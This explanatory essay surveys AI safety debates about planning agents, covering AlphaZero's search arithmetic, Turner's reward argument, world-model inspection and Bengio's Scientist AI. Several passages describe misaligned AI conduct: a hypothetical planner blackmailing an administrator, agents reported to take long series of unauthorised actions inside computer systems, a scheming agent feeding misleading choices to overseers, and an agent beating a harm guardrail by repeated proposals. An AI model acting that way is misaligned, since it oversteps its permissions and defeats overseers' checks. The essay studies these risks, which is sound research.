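In February 2024, Belrose and Pope replied to the argument that training will probably produce schemers because far more goals would lead an AI to scheme than to behave well sincerely. They pointed out that similar reasoning predicts that neural networks can't generalise, because far more of the functions that fit the training examples fail on new examples than succeed. Yet networks do generalise, including one that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. Counting the possibilities is therefore a poor guide to what training produces.

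Belrose and Pope also considered an AI that searches for plans that score well on some internal objective. In their example, a language model proposes N plans for an operation, a classifier estimates the chance that each will lead to a malpractice lawsuit, and the hospital uses the plan with the lowest estimate. They expected a large enough N to produce plans that the classifier misjudges, such as having the staff clean the operating room for ever and never operate. They did not expect it to produce ruthless ways of avoiding lawsuits, such as blackmailing the administrator into cancelling all surgery, because the classifier learned from ordinary plans, and nothing in them would train it to give blackmail the lowest estimate.

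The language model limits this search too. If it would write a certain plan once in a billion attempts on average, a million attempts have at most a 0.1% chance of including it.

But this system can only evaluate complete plans. Suppose a plan has ten steps, and the language model proposes the right next step 10% of the time. The model would write the whole plan correctly about once in 10 billion attempts. A planner that could recognise each right step as soon as it appeared would need about ten attempts per step, or 100 in all. Search can therefore move much further from a model's trained behaviour when it can evaluate unfinished plans. AlphaZero does this with its value estimates, but DeepSeek found it difficult in ordinary reasoning.

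### When more search is worth the cost

One reader complained that arguments like this treat planning as a small correction to learned reactions. Belrose replied in the comments that planning agents would not move "arbitrarily" far from their prior, meaning the behaviour they had learned before any planning, because search takes computing power.

The commenter who made the frog comparison replied that an agent should keep searching for as long as it expects the improvement to be worth more than the computing costs. Suppose investigating an unusual plan costs $1, and the plan has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being better than the usual one. The investigation is worthwhile if the improvement would be worth more than $1,000. An agent should therefore investigate many such plans when choosing a company's strategy, but not when choosing a birthday card.

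Belrose is right that the cost of computing limits search. But it limits search least for the most important decisions, and the limit weakens as computing gets cheaper.

### How long an unlikely move has to wait

The rule that AlphaZero uses to choose which move to examine shows how this works in practice. The move with the highest score gets the next simulation, or round of search:

Q + c × P × √N / (1 + n)

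Suppose that c is 1.25 and that values run from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. The network's favourite move has a prior P close to 1 and a value Q of 0.1, and the search has chosen it every time so far. Another move has a prior of 0.001, no visits and a starting value of 0. After N simulations their scores are:

- favourite: 0.1 + 1.25 × √N / (1 + N)
- unlikely move: 0.001 × 1.25 × √N

As N grows, the favourite's bonus shrinks and the other move's bonus increases. The search first tries the unlikely move after about 8,300 simulations. AlphaZero ran only 800 per move in training, too few to reach that point. In matches it searched about 80,000 chess positions a second, so it would have reached that point in about a tenth of a second.

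The wait depends heavily on the prior:

| Prior of the unlikely move | Simulations before the first try |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 12 |
| 0.01 | 220 |
| 0.001 | 8,300 |
| 0.0001 | 660,000 |

The commenter's own example was Move 37, a famous surprise from AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol in 2016. DeepMind said that AlphaGo had put the chance of a human playing it at one in 10,000. (AlphaGo used a different constant, so the last row is only a rough guide to how much search that move needed.)

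This kind of planner also tries unlikely moves sooner when the favourite's value is lower. If that value were −0.1 instead of 0.1, the search would try the move with a prior of 0.001 after about 120 simulations. If it were 0.9, it would take about 520,000 simulations.

If the unlikely move turns out to be worth 0.5, its score after one visit is about 0.56, compared with 0.11 for the favourite, so the search keeps returning to it. After roughly another 8,300 simulations, or about 16,600 in total, it has more visits than the favourite, and AlphaZero plays it even though the network gave it only one chance in 1,000.

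Silver and colleagues added random noise to the priors during training to help the search find unlikely moves with only 800 simulations. If the noise raised a move's prior from 0.001 to 0.05, the search would try that move after about 27 simulations. If the search then visits the move often, the network learns to give it a much higher prior, so small departures from the network's earlier behaviour can add up over many searches.

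### Where more search stops helping

The calculation assumed that the network rated a good move highly as soon as the search tried it. If the move instead sacrifices a piece and wins much later, and the network rates the resulting position at −0.1, the search won't try the move a second time until it has run about 106,000 simulations. This kind of search does find the best move eventually, as the commenter said, but a poor value estimate can make it take impractically long.

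Such errors can occur even in fairly small games. *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games*, by Kong, Ram and Yu, tested AlphaZero on Connect Four and on Chomp, in which players take turns biting pieces off a chocolate bar and try not to eat the poisoned square. Researchers can check any move in these games against perfect play. AlphaZero played both games strongly but not perfectly.

In a board game, more search tends to correct the network's mistakes, because the rules are exact and every game ends with a result. The hospital planner has nothing similar to correct its classifier, so a larger N takes it further from normal hospital practice without necessarily reducing lawsuits. Moving far from trained behaviour is therefore different from pursuing a goal effectively, though participants in the debate tended to treat the two as the same. A coding agent that can test its plans is more like AlphaZero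 in this respect, while an agent that plans a company's next ten years is more like the hospital planner.

A planner also can't consider anything that its model leaves out. AlphaZero's model of chess contains only positions and legal moves, so no amount of search would lead it to distract its opponent or take over more computers. An agent with a model of the company that runs it could consider such actions.

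Readers of the debate also asked how to measure distance from the prior. One suggested that Bertsekas's result about the Newton step might limit how far planning can take an agent. But that result concerns a policy's performance on its objective, and two policies that perform similarly can behave very differently. Another reader pointed out that a good planner might adopt radical new hospital policies while staying close to its prior by some mathematical measure. An agent that deletes a customer's database once in 1,000 decisions instead of never has barely changed its probabilities, but it could do the customer serious harm.

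### Does AlphaZero optimise its reward?

The AI safety researcher Alex Turner made a related argument about what a planning agent aims at. In *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, he criticised the common idea that reinforcement learning produces agents that seek reward. In a policy gradient method, the reward only sets the size and direction of each change to the agent's parameters, so the finished agent may have no representation of the reward.

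The commenter from the frog debate replied that this doesn't apply to agents that plan. A participant in *Why do you think that a model-based approach will outperform a model-free* made the same objection, quoting Turner's remark that model-based algorithms "do optimize the reward". Turner answered that he had been discussing two quite different algorithms.

Turner agreed that an agent which searched as far as the actual rewards would be optimising them. But AlphaZero judges most positions with a value network trained on past rewards, so he thought AlphaZero might be pursuing something that had correlated with reward in training, such as capturing pieces. The commenter answered that a long enough search reaches the ends of games, where the rules determine the true result, and that these results gradually outweigh the network's errors.

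As evidence, the commenter pointed out that Go programs using tree search give up territory when they are ahead, to make the win safer, and take big risks when they are behind. A program should play this way if only winning counts. But this behaviour doesn't settle the argument, because a value network trained only on wins and losses would also learn to ignore the margin of victory.

Both descriptions can be true of one chess program. Suppose its network gives a value of 0.8 to any position in which it has won the enemy queen, but in this game taking the queen allows a forced checkmate four moves later. The program takes the queen if its search stops before the checkmate, but leaves it alone if the search is long enough to reach the checkmate, which has a value of −1 under the rules. The network's weights are the same in both cases, but the longer search bases the move on the result of the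 game instead of the learned estimate.

Turner and the commenter largely agree about how AlphaZero works, so much of their argument is about the word "optimise". How an agent behaves when its learned estimate differs from its reward matters more. Near the end of a chess game, search can often reach the result, so the commenter's description fits well, but Turner's fits better in the opening, where search hardly ever gets that far. It should also fit most planning outside games, since an agent can't search ahead to the final result of a ten-year strategy. The agent's choices would then depend on how well its value estimates generalise to plans unlike any in its training.

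The participant who quoted Turner also argued that if an outer training process adjusts a planner to earn more reward, the planner will learn to optimise that reward. But the training process would equally favour a planner that pursued a different goal, if that goal had always coincided with the reward.

Belrose and Pope discuss a version of this puzzle that the philosopher Jerry Fodor raised about frogs. Where nearly every small black dot is a fly, natural selection can't favour frogs that aim at flies over frogs that aim at dots. Belrose and Pope think the frog has no precise inner goal to discover, only its behaviour. That may be all there is to say about a frog that snaps at every dot, but a planner's behaviour also depends on how long it searches. Two programs that make the same moves with 800 simulations might make different ones with 800,000, so a company that tests an agent with little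 computing power may learn little about what the agent would do with more.

### Are reactive policies safer?

In 2026, AI companies reported that agents trained partly by reinforcement learning had taken long series of unauthorised actions. These reports are evidence against the hope that reinforcement learning without a built-in planner will keep an agent close to familiar, harmless behaviour.

They don't show that purely reactive policies are dangerous, because these agents could reason at length before acting and may well have planned. But the number of steps they took doesn't prove that they planned. An agent that responds to each failed login by trying another account could get a long way into a computer system without looking ahead, much as Herbert collected cans without a plan. Preparation, such as saving a password the agent had no use for until much later, would be better evidence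 of planning.

Unauthorised actions do not necessarily involve scheming, to which Belrose and Pope gave a probability of perhaps 0.1% or less. An agent may break a rule because that is the quickest way to finish its task, without hiding any long-term aim. The damage to the company whose system it enters may be the same as if it were scheming.

### Reading an agent's world model

Belrose and Pope are reassured partly because they expect search to change little. Other researchers think world models could make AI safer, because people might be able to inspect what an agent expects to happen.

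Richens and colleagues' theorem gives some support to the hope that developers could check a capable agent's plans before it carries them out. If developers can recover the agent's world model from its choices, they could use that model to predict a plan's likely results. The recovered model should be more accurate for more capable agents, which are also the ones most in need of checking.

But the theorem guarantees little about rare events, so the recovered model could leave out rare accidents. The procedure also relies on the agent pursuing each goal it receives. A scheming agent might make misleading choices during the test, and the theorem would then guarantee nothing about what the agent knows.

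Looking inside the network doesn't require the agent's choices to be honest. Bush and colleagues read a Sokoban agent's intended route before it moved, and an overseer could use the same method to stop a bad plan. But the researchers knew which facts about the board to look for, and nobody has a comparable list for an agent that deals with people. A separate world model isn't necessarily readable either. MuZero's internal states, for example, needn't correspond to board positions. Even a perfectly readable world model would show what the agent expected to happen, but not which outcome it was trying to bring about.

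### A world model without an agent

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues propose building a world model without an agent. They call this design Scientist AI. One part generates theories that could explain the data. The other uses those theories to answer questions, and gives probabilities that reflect how uncertain the theories are. Developers would train the system to explain what it observes, without rewarding it for changing the world or pleasing people.

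Scientists could use it to choose experiments or interpret results. It could also act as a guardrail for an ordinary agent, by estimating the chance that a proposed action would cause harm and blocking the action if that chance was too high.

A guardrail of this kind would have the same problem as the hospital's classifier. Suppose it misses 1% of harmful plans, and its mistakes are independent. If an agent responds to each refusal by proposing another harmful plan, there is a 63% chance that at least one of the first 100 will get through. A company would therefore have to treat repeated refusals as a warning about the agent, instead of letting it keep trying.

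It would also be easy to turn a good Scientist AI into an agent. Someone could ask it which action was most likely to achieve a goal, take that action, report what happened and ask again. A short program could automate this. The combined system would plan with a world model, much like the designs that Byrnes and LeCun describe, even though the part that Bengio's team had built only answered questions. Safety would then depend on who could use the Scientist AI and what they were allowed to ask it.
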